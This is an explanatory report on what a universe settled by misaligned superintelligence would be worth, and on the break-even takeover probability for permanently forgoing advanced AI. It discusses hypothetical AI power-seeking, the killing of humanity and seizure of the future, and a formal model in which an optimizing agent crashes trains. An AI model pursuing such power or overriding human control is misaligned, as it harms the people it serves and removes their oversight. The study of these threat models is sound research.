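# What a Universe Settled by Misaligned AI Would Be Worth, and When Giving Up Advanced AI Is the Better Bet

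## The futures being compared

This report is about what the universe would be worth if misaligned AI settled it. In that future, people build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best human ability in practically every field. The AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. It takes and keeps control of the future, and spreads to other stars and galaxies. Much of the writing on AI risk is about how likely such a takeover is and how to prevent it. The worth of the resulting universe also matters, because it affects how much risk of a takeover people should accept before deciding not to build superintelligence.

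In this report, "misaligned" applies only to an AI that has taken permanent control. The word is also used more loosely, for example to describe a chatbot that flatters its users.

### Why a misaligned AI might spread through space

An AI might aim to prove as many theorems as possible, to manufacture as much of some product as possible, or to keep one particular machine running forever. These goals have little in common, but an AI that plans competently toward any of them will do better with more energy and raw material, and with nobody around who can switch it off. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, hypothesizes that agents that plan well and understand their situation will, by default, have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with whatever else they are after. Philosophers call such reasons instrumental, meaning that the AI need not care about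 power, or about space, for its own sake.

The argument requires a goal that is large in scale. An AI that aims only to keep one building at 20 degrees may have no use for a second star, though it might take a few as insurance. The theorem-prover can use every star, because each one can power more computers and there are always more theorems to prove.

Expansion also seems to require relatively few resources. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) sketches how a civilization could do it within known physics. The civilization would take Mercury apart over about 31 years to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors would power launchers that fire probes straight at other galaxies, each carrying a 30-gram machine able to copy itself using material from an asteroid. In the most demanding of the paper's four designs, the swarm needs six hours to power launches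 to every galaxy within range. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tons instead, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale. Nobody can build these machines today, and the plan assumes AI advanced enough to run them. A superintelligence could presumably supply both more easily than the future humans Armstrong and Sandberg had in mind.

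An AI takeover leaves behind an agent that then does something with the universe. If an asteroid killed every human instead, the galaxies would stay as they are, unless a later species on Earth or elsewhere changed them. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction between a nuclear meltdown and losing control of a capable AI. Contamination from a meltdown is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or outwit the people trying to contain it.

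In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) describes an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The asteroid plainly qualifies because it would annihilate that life. A misaligned superintelligence is harder to classify, because it is arguably Earth-originating intelligent life itself and might put more of the universe to use than humans ever would have. Its takeover could kill everyone alive, which is terrible on almost any moral view, but whether it would also curtail the potential of intelligent life depends on what the AI's universe is worth.

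Some AI catastrophes, like the asteroid, would leave the reachable universe empty. An AI could help kill everyone with an engineered disease and then break down because nobody was left to run the power stations it still depended on. Or it could survive but stay on Earth because its goals could be satisfied there. So the expected value of the misaligned future, written M, is a probability-weighted average over everything that might follow a takeover, including these outcomes.

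### The size of the reachable universe

The accelerating expansion of space limits how far anyone can travel. Galaxies beyond a certain distance recede so fast that even light leaving Earth today would never reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years and counts about 20 billion galaxies within it, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These are less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. The figures rest on the standard cosmological model, in which the acceleration continues. Armstrong and Sandberg get a lower count of 4.13 billion galaxies for probes launched at 99% of the speed of light, partly because they include only bright galaxies.

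Bostrom set out to estimate a lower bound on how many lives the stars could support. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy clusters that contains the Milky Way, which he assumed has about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could therefore support about 10²⁵ simulated people, and the whole supercluster about 10³⁸ at any one time. If each of them lives for a century, about 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster. Bostrom also did the calculation without simulated people, assuming 10 billion biological humans around each star, and the loss was still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

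*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) instead estimates how many biological human lives the whole future would contain if humanity stopped spreading at various points. The last column below shows each estimate divided by the one for the reachable universe.

| How far humanity spreads | Future lives | Share of the largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | at most 1 in 10²⁹ |
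| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 1 in a billion |
| Reachable universe | 10⁴⁵ | all of it |

If the people were digital, the figure in the bottom row would rise to 10⁵⁴. Newberry concedes that the evidence is weaker for larger scenarios. The paper's text also gives figures for the last two rows that differ from these by a factor of ten, but the rows are so far apart that this hardly matters.

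How a moral theory treats numbers of this size does matter. The total view holds that an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, whoever has it. The roughly eight billion people alive now, or about 10¹⁰, are one part in 10³⁵ of the 10⁴⁵ possible lives. Nearly everything that happens on Earth therefore has almost no effect on the sum, including the deaths of everyone alive during a takeover or a golden age on this planet lasting a hundred million years. The sum depends almost entirely on how much of the universe somebody settles and how well or badly things go there.

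Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the total view, and moral theories that give special weight to people who already exist reach different results. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on full utilitarianism. Bostrom points out that the sum could include friendship, beauty or noble character as well as happiness, provided that the value of a life doesn't depend on when it is lived or shrink because many other people also live good lives. He adds that even these conditions can be loosened somewhat.

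### The four futures

In the good AI future, which has value A, people build superintelligence, and they or successors they chose settle the universe with its help. The definition includes successors because a good future need not contain biological humans or keep humans in charge forever. Carlsmith also does not assume that humans should always keep power; the worry is about AI systems taking it from them.

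In the misaligned future, the AI controls the universe and uses it for its own ends. Humans may be dead, or may survive in a small part of it that the AI leaves to them.

The remaining possibility is permanent restraint, in which humanity never builds superintelligence. The value of that future, R, depends almost entirely on whether people ever settle space.

If people stay near Earth, billions at a time might live well for millions of years. In human terms this could be a splendid future, but it is negligible in the total-view sum, since even a full Solar System holds only one part in 10¹⁸ of the lives that the reachable universe could. It therefore counts as "empty", as does a universe that no civilization ever settles, which is the zero point of the scale. A civilization that filled only the Milky Way would contain an enormous number of lives, but on Newberry's figures it would still round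 to empty.

A future counts as "human-settled" here if humans without superintelligence spread from galaxy to galaxy, however slowly. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range, and a delay of 100 million years about 2%. Travelling slowly would put far more out of range, because the volume within reach shrinks with the cube of the speed. Ships that average a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light could, though that would still be something like 20 million galaxies. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a ship from Earth may not escape the Milky Way.

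The crews are another difficulty. Crossing from one group of galaxies to the next would take millions of years, and Ord thinks such journeys would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. Armstrong and Sandberg observe that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would count as a self-copying probe. But it would weigh thousands of tons, accelerate poorly and have serious social problems. Restraint forbids only superintelligence, so simpler machines could travel first and prepare the destinations. A 1980 probe design, which Armstrong and Sandberg use as their upper limit on weight, needs only basic AI. All this leaves the human-settled version of R very uncertain, and it might be close to A or a thousandth of A or less.

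Giving up advanced AI permanently would also require every settlement to hold back for billions of years, since any one of them could build it. It is reasonable to find this unbelievable. The comparison assumes it so that we can ask whether such a future would be worth choosing over a gamble on superintelligence.

Companies that build AI are already discussing a milder form of restraint. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, so the restraint they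 propose is conditional. A pause of that kind, even a very long one, gives up almost none of the reachable universe. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. By contrast, permanent restraint with everyone still near Earth would give up practically all of the reachable universe.

Another assumption in all four futures is that nobody else reaches these galaxies first. Bostrom notes that this becomes less certain as the region gets larger, which is one reason he stopped at the Virgo Supercluster.

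### Where the misaligned future might fall on the scale

Placing M on the same scale requires two more terms. A moral patient is a being whose welfare or interests matter for its own sake. Most people would say that a human child is a moral patient and a thermostat is not, but it is an open question whether an AI, or anything an AI might create, would be one. A suffering risk is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth.

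People who have thought about the misaligned future give three answers about its value. The first is that M is about zero, so the AI's universe would be hardly better or worse than an empty one. The second is that M is positive, and perhaps a sizeable fraction of A, because the AI's universe would contain much that is worth having. The third is that M is negative, because suffering would outweigh whatever was good, and it would have been better if nobody had settled the universe.

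Someone can take all three seriously at once, because M is an expected value. They might think the AI's universe would most likely be worthless and still put M well below zero because of a small chance that it would be full of misery.

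## How the misaligned future's value sets the break-even probability

Suppose people must choose, once and for all, between building superintelligence and permanent restraint. If they build it, there is a probability p that a misaligned AI takes control, which gives a future worth M. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p, they get the good AI future, worth A. Building therefore has an expected value of

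(1 − p)A + pM

while restraint is worth R. The break-even probability, p*, is the chance of takeover at which the two are equal. Writing p* for p, setting the expression equal to R and rearranging gives A − R = p*(A − M), so

p* = (A − R) / (A − M)

If the chance of takeover is below p*, building is the better bet. If it is above p*, restraint is. The result is sometimes easier to think about as odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

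p* / (1 − p*) = (A − R) / (R − M)

On the right-hand side, A − R is what building can gain compared with restraint, and R − M is what it can lose. If people stand to gain one unit and lose three, they should build only if the odds of takeover are below one to three, meaning a probability below 25%.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. For AI, the treatment is permanent restraint, and the disease is that superintelligence would take over if anyone built it. B is then R − M and H is A − R, which gives p* again.

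Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula goes wrong if the outcome is part of the definition of the disease, because the doctor then counts it twice, once in the probability and once in the values. This mistake is easy to make with AI. Many people estimate the chance of an "existential catastrophe", which on Bostrom's definition may not include every takeover. Suppose A is 1 and takeover has a 40% chance, with half of takeovers leading to a universe worth 0.5 and half to a worthless one. Then M is 0.25 and building is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. A forecaster who counts only the worthless half as catastrophes will report a risk of 20%. Combining that 20% with an M of 0.25 gives 0.85, which is too high because the better takeovers both lower the reported risk and raise M. So p has to be the chance of takeover, whatever the AI does afterwards.

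### Thresholds for different values of M and R

p* depends only on the relative positions of A, R and M, so we can set A to 1 and keep the empty universe at 0. The table gives p* for three outcomes of restraint: an empty universe (R = 0), human settlement worth half as much as the good AI future (R = 0.5), and human settlement worth nearly as much (R = 0.9).

| Value of M | p* if R = 0 | p* if R = 0.5 | p* if R = 0.9 |
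|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none, always build | none, always build | 25% |
| 0.1 | none, always build | 56% | 11% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| −1 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| −10 | 9% | 5% | 0.9% |
| −100 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

When R and M are both zero, p* is 100%. Restraint and takeover both lead to a universe worth nothing, so any chance of the good AI future is worth taking. On the total view, this holds even if the takeover kills everyone alive. If R stays at zero but the misaligned future is as bad as the good one is good, p* falls to 50%. If it is ten times as bad, p* is about 9%.

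M appears only in the formula's denominator, so lowering M divides the thresholds in every column by the same factor. Lowering it from 0 to −1 halves them, and lowering it from 0 to −10 divides them by 11.

The value of restraint can matter just as much. When M is zero, p* is 1 − R, so if humans could do 90% as well without superintelligence, a risk above 10% is too high, even if nobody would suffer in the AI's universe. This may be why some published thresholds are very low. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a benevolent planner would accept a one-off, immediate risk of extinction only below 0.28%, even though they give the welfare of misaligned AI no weight. In the formula above, a threshold of 0.28% with M = 0 would mean that R is 99.72% of A. If people could travel only slowly, R might instead be around 0.001, and the threshold with M = 0 would be 99.9%,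 practically the same as for an empty universe.

Few people have a firm view of what R is worth. Health economists face a similar problem when they value life with an illness, and they use a method called the standard gamble. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) asked 302 members of the British public to compare ten years of living with seizures from a brain tumour with a gamble that gave either ten years of perfect health or a painless death within a week. The lowest chance of perfect health at which someone would take the gamble is the value they place on living with the seizures, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. For one seizure a year in which the patient stays fully aware, the mean value was 0.504. So on average people would accept roughly a 50% risk of death to escape the seizures and the worry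 and isolation that come with them.

In the AI version of the gamble, restraint is the certain option. Anyone who says that R is 0.5 and M is 0 should be willing to swap restraint for a coin toss between the good AI future and an empty universe. If they find that reckless, either their R is higher than 0.5 or they care about something the calculation leaves out. Robinson and colleagues also offered gambles in which the worst outcome was a severe illness instead of death. People valued that illness at 0.318 on average. Someone who values a middling state at 0.5 should accept up to a 50% risk of death to escape it, but up to a 73% risk of that illness. In the same way, a higher M raises the acceptable risk of takeover.

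The sum mostly leaves out the fate of people alive today, who will all die eventually if nothing changes. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only existing people, compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". If only existing people count, A, R and M all have different values, and so does the threshold.

### When there is no threshold

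The formula for p* works only when R lies between M and A. If M and A are both greater than R, building is the better bet at any risk of takeover, because even a certain takeover is better than restraint. With R = 0.5 and M = 0.6, the formula gives a p* of 125%, but a probability can't exceed 100%.

If M and A are both less than R, restraint is the better choice whatever the probability of an AI takeover, even if it is zero. Someone might hold this view because they think any settled universe, even one run by humans, would contain more suffering than its happiness could make up for. A would then be negative, and it would be best to leave the galaxies unsettled.

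Someone could also put A below R and M above R. The threshold is then reversed, and building is the better bet only if takeover is *more* likely than p*. Anyone with these values thinks a misaligned AI would run the universe better than people or their chosen successors would.

The total view gives a strange result when R is almost zero. If people stay on Earth, R is at most about 10⁻²⁹ on Newberry's figures. Suppose a misaligned AI wasted every galaxy except one, which it used as well as people would have. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, M would be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. That is a negligible fraction of A, but it is more than 10¹⁸ times R, so there is no threshold, and the total view favors building an AI even if it is certain to take over. *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts this sort of implication when it discusses "paperclippers", AIs that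 turn everything into paperclips or something equally pointless. It agrees that the formula allows a reader who thinks such an outcome is good to conclude that "rushing toward AI is good".

A tiny positive M changes very little, though. When R is zero, the threshold is 100% if M is zero and 99% if M is −0.01. Whether M is slightly above or slightly below zero matters only to someone who thinks takeover is practically certain. A negative M has to be comparable in size to A before it affects anyone else's choice. *Pausing AI is positive expected value* assigns 10²⁶ to the good outcome and −10¹⁸ to the bad one. Its M is a hundred-millionth the size of A, so p* is 99.999999% if R is zero. The argument for a pause then has to rest on the hope that waiting makes a good outcome more likely, because the badness of the bad outcome contributes almost nothing.

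The formula also works in reverse, to find how bad M would have to be for someone who already has an estimate of p. Restraint is better if M is less than R − (A − R)(1 − p)/p. With A = 1, this gives:

| Chance of takeover | If R = 0, restraint wins when M is below | If R = 0.5, restraint wins when M is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −99 | −49 |
| 10% | −9 | −4 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.11 | 0.44 |

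If someone thinks the risk of misalignment is 10% and that restraint would leave space empty, they should choose restraint only if the misaligned future is more than nine times as bad as the good one is good. At 90% risk, the misaligned future only has to be more than one-ninth as bad as the good one is good.

The break-even probability p* compares building superintelligence with never building it, so someone whose p is below p* may still do better to wait if waiting lowers the risk. With A = 1, removing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.01 when M is zero and 0.11 when M is −10. A worse M therefore makes delay and safety research more valuable, even if it isn't bad enough to justify giving up superintelligence forever.

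### A small chance of extreme suffering

Suppose that after a takeover there is a 90% chance that the universe is worth 0, a 9% chance that it is worth 0.3, and a 1% chance that it is worth −5. Then

M = 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.01 × (−5) = −0.023

If restraint leaves the universe empty, p* is about 98%. The good and bad possibilities for the AI's universe nearly cancel, so the threshold is almost the same as if that universe were certain to be worthless.

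Many people think suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. If it counts a hundred times as much, the −5 becomes −500, M becomes about −4.97, and p* drops to about 17%. The forecast hasn't changed, and there is still a 99% chance that the AI's universe won't contain the extreme suffering.

The weight on suffering and the probability of suffering affect M only through their product, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect. If the hundredfold weight is right but the chance of the terrible outcome is 0.1% instead of 1%, then M is about −0.47 and p* rises from 17% to about 68%. It is hard to see how anybody could tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance for an event like this one.

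Anyone who reweights the suffering in M also has to reweight the suffering in A. Suppose the good AI future contains 1.01 units of happiness and 0.01 units of suffering, for a total of 1. Counting suffering a hundredfold cuts that total to 0.01, and p* falls to about 0.2%. With twice as much suffering, A is negative and restraint is the better choice at any level of risk. So for people who give suffering this much weight, the small amount of it in a good future can matter as much to the decision as the large amount in a bad one.

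Takeovers that leave the universe empty pull M toward zero. If an AI-settled universe would be worth −10 but only a fifth of takeovers lead to settlement, M is −2 and p* is 33%, compared with 9% if every takeover led to settlement. Positive values of M also shrink. When R is 0.5, an AI-settled universe worth 0.6 would make building the better bet at any risk if every takeover led to it. If only half do, M is 0.3 and building is the better bet only when the risk is below about 71%.

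### Averaging over different views of M

A person may also be unsure which estimate of M to believe. Suppose they give equal credence to M = 0 and M = −10, and think R is 0. They should average the two values of M, which gives −5 and a threshold of 17%. Averaging the thresholds for the two values, 100% and 9%, would give the wrong answer of 55%.

With a 40% risk of takeover, for example, building is worth 0.6 if M is 0, and 0.6 − 4 = −3.4 if M is −10. The average is −1.4, so restraint is clearly better, even though 40% is well below 55%.

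If A and R are fixed and A is greater than R, averaging thresholds always makes too much risk look acceptable. A threshold can't go below zero, however bad M gets. Going from M = 0 to M = −10 lowers it by 91 percentage points, but going from −10 to −100 lowers it by only eight more, so an average of thresholds barely reflects how much worse −100 is. The correct shortcut is to average the reciprocals. Thresholds of 1 and 1/11 have reciprocals of 1 and 11, which average to 6, so the combined threshold is 1/6, or about 17%.

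This is straightforward when the uncertainty is about facts, such as whether the AI would create beings that suffer. Uncertainty about ethics raises a further problem. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should weigh each theory by both how likely it is and how much is at stake if it is true. In one of their examples, a doctor has a single vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The human would gain 50 units of welfare from the whole vial and the chimpanzee would gain 100, or they could share it and gain 49 each. The doctor thinks the chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all. Sharing is therefore worth 73.5 units on average, compared with 50 for giving the whole vial to either patient, so the doctor should share.

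MacAskill and Ord object to the obvious alternative, following whichever theory seems most likely, because its advice depends on how finely one divides up the theories. Someone who gives utilitarianism a 60% chance of being right and an opposing theory 40% would have to switch to the opposing theory on learning that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, each with 30%. This seems a good reason to prefer averaging, but they defend averaging only for theories whose scales of value can be compared.

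The doctor can compare the two theories because the human's welfare has the same value on both. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) treats this as one of the clearest cases, because if two views differ only about who counts, it is natural to hold the value of everyone else fixed. Uncertainty about whether AIs are moral patients fits this pattern, so we can fix the value of a human life and then estimate M both if AIs count and if they don't. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* also recommends human welfare as the common measure, for artificial systems as well as animals, because people know the value of welfare from their own experience.

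Even when moral views share a common unit, one view can largely determine the average. On Newberry's figures, a billion times as much is at stake if digital people are moral patients as if they are not, so even a 1% credence that they are would determine p* almost entirely. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, call this "overpowering". They show that in several kinds of choice involving very large populations, averaging across theories gives the total view's answer even for someone who thinks the total view is very unlikely to be true. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the averaging method, and Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with that reaction.

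Disagreement about how much suffering matters is harder to handle, because it isn't clear which values the two sides share. In Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Brian Tomasik imagines Jim, who has a fairly painless childhood, gets cancer at 23 and dies after several months of pain. On one moral view, the happiness in Jim's life outweighs the suffering ten to one, and on the other the ratio is reversed. Someone gives each view a 50% chance. If they set the happiness at +10 on both views, the suffering is −1 on the first and −100 on the second, and Jim's life is bad on average. If they set the suffering at −1 on both views, the happiness is +10 on the first and +0.1 on the second, and Jim's life is good on average.

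The break-even probability has the same problem. Suppose the good AI future contains only happiness and the misaligned future contains only suffering, in a tenth of the amount. If happiness and suffering count equally, then A is 1, M is −0.1 and p* is 91%. If suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, p* is 9%. Suppose someone gives these two views equal credence. If a unit of happiness is worth the same on both, the averages are A = 1 and M = −5.05, and p* is 17%. If a unit of suffering is worth the same on both, the averages are A = 0.505 and M = −0.1, and p* is 83%.

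One proposed solution is to rescale every theory so that the distance between its best and worst outcomes is the same. For these futures, that gives a threshold of 50%, the same as averaging the two thresholds. So averaging, which is wrong for factual uncertainty, is right if one accepts this way of comparing moral theories. *Moral Uncertainty* rejects it. For example, if a world of 100 humans is worth 100, adding 800 animals leaves its value at 100 if animals don't count, but raises it to 500 if each animal counts half as much as a human. Rescaling shrinks the 500 to 100 and the value of the humans to 20, as if anyone who came to care about animals must think that humans matter only a fifth as much as before.

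Tomasik thinks there is no correct exchange rate, and prefers to imagine a parliament in which factions for each moral view bargain and divide resources. This approach suits charitable giving better than superintelligence, because superintelligence can't be partly built. But the factions most worried about suffering might still agree to build it in return for a large effort to prevent the worst kinds of takeover.

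A more direct approach is to ask how someone came to give suffering so much weight. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Ursula, who used to think that harmful acts were ten times as wrong as harmful omissions and now thinks they are equally wrong. She may have decided that omissions are worse than she had thought, or that acts are less bad. These are different changes of mind, even though they lead to the same ranking. Similarly, someone may have concluded that agony is far worse than they had realized, in which case happiness keeps its old value and the threshold in the example is 17%. Or they may have concluded that happiness isn't worth very much, in which case the threshold is 83%. If they can't say which, they don't have a single break-even probability.

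## The argument that it would be worth almost nothing

The best-known reason for putting M near zero is the fragility of value, the claim that a future optimized for goals slightly different from the right ones loses nearly all its value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the idea in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of value unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. They must also inherit what he calls "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to criticize and revise their morals, so his view allows today's moral opinions to change.

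### How losing one value could ruin the rest

Yudkowsky imagines powerful minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom, the desire not to keep repeating the same thing, might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A mind that cared about everything except subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this is possible.

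He says that more than one of these omissions would be fatal, but not that all of them would be. Another of his essays, *In Praise of Boredom*, puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list. He thinks we might want to be friends with aliens that had evolved just these few qualities.

These omissions do so much harm because the AI is a strong optimizer. Someone who cares nothing about a river may still leave it clean, because they have no use for it. An agent that wants as much as possible of something else will use the river if it gains anything at all from it. It will give up everything its goals leave out for a tiny gain in what they include.

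Carlsmith describes a more general version of the argument, called extremal Goodhart after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Two sets of goals may agree closely over the limited range of situations people normally encounter. A strong optimizer searches far outside that range, where the agreement may break down. The best possible outcome by one set of goals may then be no better than a random outcome by the other. If a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing, the AI's universe is worth nothing too. The argument implies a value of zero rather than a negative one because the AI isn't aiming at what people hate any more than at what they love.

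Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't come to see its goal as pointless, because it would judge the goal by its own values, which give it no reason to change. Boredom isn't a universal feature of intelligence either. An efficient agent explores for as long as exploring helps it achieve its goal, and then keeps using the best option it has found. People like novelty for its own sake because of how evolution happened to build them.

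The article *Complexity of value* argues that an AI that learns to answer many kinds of factual question correctly will probably pick up a general method, and so will do well on new kinds. It argues that ethics has no such simple core, so an AI that behaves well in three kinds of situation may behave badly in a fourth. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions can correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a mind with the wrong goals. His paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) concludes that the problem is solvable, though not by any simple design, and recommends that AI learn human values in detail and use them as a basis for further reflection.

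### A universe of squiggles

In 2022 Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this reasoning to the kind of AI people are likely to build. He expects that if humanity makes superintelligences without understanding how they reason, they will kill everyone and then do something boring with the universe. He pictures galaxies full of "molecular squiggles", tiny structures that the AI happens to want and makes in vast numbers. He uses squiggles as his example instead of the traditional paperclips because the AI needn't want anything a person would recognize.

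Soares thinks a typical misaligned AI would do much worse with the universe than a typical species of evolved aliens. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, but people ended up wanting other things, such as friendship and adventure. He describes such goals as fragments of the original target. Aliens would have different fragments of a similar target, so he expects some overlap with ours; they might care about their young, for instance. AI training selects for doing well at tasks that people chose because the tasks seem to need intelligence. He sees much less reason for fragments of that target to resemble human values.

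Overlap could also make things worse. A species needs some idea of suffering before it can enjoy inflicting it, and Soares expects both the best and the worst alien civilizations to be conscious. He guesses that the overlap helps on balance. He also doubts that anyone could get that benefit by keeping AIs in a pen and rewarding them for multiplying, because AIs are built so differently from animals and the pen would poorly reproduce the conditions in which animals evolved.

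Soares ranks a future guided by humanity's considered values with the help of superintelligence highest, followed by humans without superintelligence, randomly chosen aliens, and a random misaligned AI. He suspects a large drop in value at each step, and gives rough probabilities that he calls unstable. His ranking makes R much smaller than A even if people settle space. If R is 0.01 and M is 0, p* is 99%. So a person can share Soares's view of what a misaligned AI would do with the universe and still think permanent restraint is a bad bet unless takeover is nearly certain. Soares wants people to delay superintelligence until they know how to align it, and then build it.

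Soares concedes that the comparison with aliens relies on a single example of an intelligent species. Critics also reply that an AI trained on human writing would be much less alien than he supposes.

A repetitive universe isn't necessarily worthless, either. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that even agents who faithfully inherit all human values might create a simple future. If people concluded after long reflection that one kind of experience was better than all others, they might fill the galaxies with it. That would look dull from outside, but not to the people having the experience. So it matters a great deal whether anyone in the AI's universe would have experiences at all.

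### Whether anyone would be there to experience it

Soares thinks a misaligned AI probably wouldn't be conscious, because powerful optimization doesn't need consciousness. He imagines a time machine that carries out a random series of actions and then checks whether the universe is full of paperclips. If it isn't, the machine resets time and tries another series. The machine doesn't plan, learn or think. But from outside it would look like a brilliant strategist, because the only history that survives is one in which its actions happened to produce the factories, space probes and defenses needed to fill the universe with paperclips.

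This shows that something could in principle steer the world very effectively without feeling anything. It is weaker evidence about any AI that people could build, because the time machine succeeds by unlimited trial and error. A real AI has to model the world, make plans, and perhaps model itself, and some people suspect that consciousness comes from these activities.

Soares disagrees with them, based on a partial theory of consciousness that he doesn't spell out. He thinks human consciousness is an accident of evolutionary history that depends on at least one mental shortcut, which other minds could easily lack. He also warns against inferring experience from behavior. Suppose people mattered morally because they silently say "I sneezed" to themselves after sneezing. Dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons as people, but that doesn't mean they also say it to themselves, because the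 silent remark is a separate process with its own causes.

He is about 90% confident that if someone made hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. The other 10% mostly reflects doubt about whether that view is right, not an expectation that an occasional one would be conscious.

Even this much confidence doesn't bring M down to zero. Suppose the remaining 10% is the chance that consciousness is common among superintelligences, and that a universe run by a conscious one would be worth half as much as A. Then M is about 0.05, even if the other 90% of outcomes are worth nothing. Soares says he would expect good outcomes from misaligned AI more often if consciousness turned out to be very common.

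Soares is also less sure than Yudkowsky that a universe without consciousness is worthless. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist. Soares gives odds of two or three to one against consciousness being widespread among advanced aliens, and a one in four chance that his thinking on this contains a huge mistake. But he finds it plausible that people would, on reflection, much prefer a universe of unconscious aliens to an empty one, if the aliens had interesting minds and a rich history and culture. If he is right, the AI's universe would have to be boring as well as unconscious to be worthless.

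### The charge of human chauvinism

Many people find this argument narrow-minded. Science fiction is full of villains who mistreat aliens and robots for being different, and Yudkowsky seems to be saying that only creatures with human values can make a future worth having.

Yudkowsky and Soares both reply that they would love a galaxy full of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures and projects. But the wish for such a galaxy is a human value, and not even all humans have it. A paperclip maximizer takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips, regardless of variety. So Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect strange minds to appear if people who value them lose control of the future to an agent that doesn't.

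Soares illustrates the point with two imaginary species. The ant-people would kill humans if they could, and are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a weaker species on a planet in their territory. Someone who cares about all thinking beings should care about both species, but shouldn't give up some of their compassion for the Fuzzies to compromise with the ant-people. Soares accepts that the standard he applies comes from human brains, because he can't see where else one could come from. But a standard can come from humans without favoring them, just as a citizen of one country can oppose nationalism.

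The article *Cosmopolitan value* describes the dispute as one about facts, and predicts that anyone who really understood what a paperclip maximizer did with the universe would be horrified. That is convincing for paperclips, but it doesn't answer a critic who expects the AI to fill the galaxies with thinking, feeling minds. Such a universe might be good by Yudkowsky's own standard. In *Value is Fragile* he asks for sentient beings, not necessarily human, who enjoy themselves, don't repeat the same experience forever, stay in touch with reality, and go on learning and choosing freely.

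### Mathematical models of fragility

Yudkowsky argued mostly from examples. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, try to make the idea precise. In their models, researchers train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then let it loose on the world without ever correcting it again. One function, f, gives the human value of each possible state of the world, and another, g, gives the agent's. The agent's optimizing power, k, moves probability toward states where g is high. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up where g is highest. One rule with this effect makes the probability of each state x proportional to

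q(x) × e^(k·g(x))

where q(x) is the state's starting probability. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if unlimited optimization drives expected human value down to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever such rule the agent uses.

Their first example is an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
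|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four outcomes. If all four start out equally likely, the rule above gives the crash a 25% chance when k is 0, 70% when k is 10 and more than 99% when k is 50.

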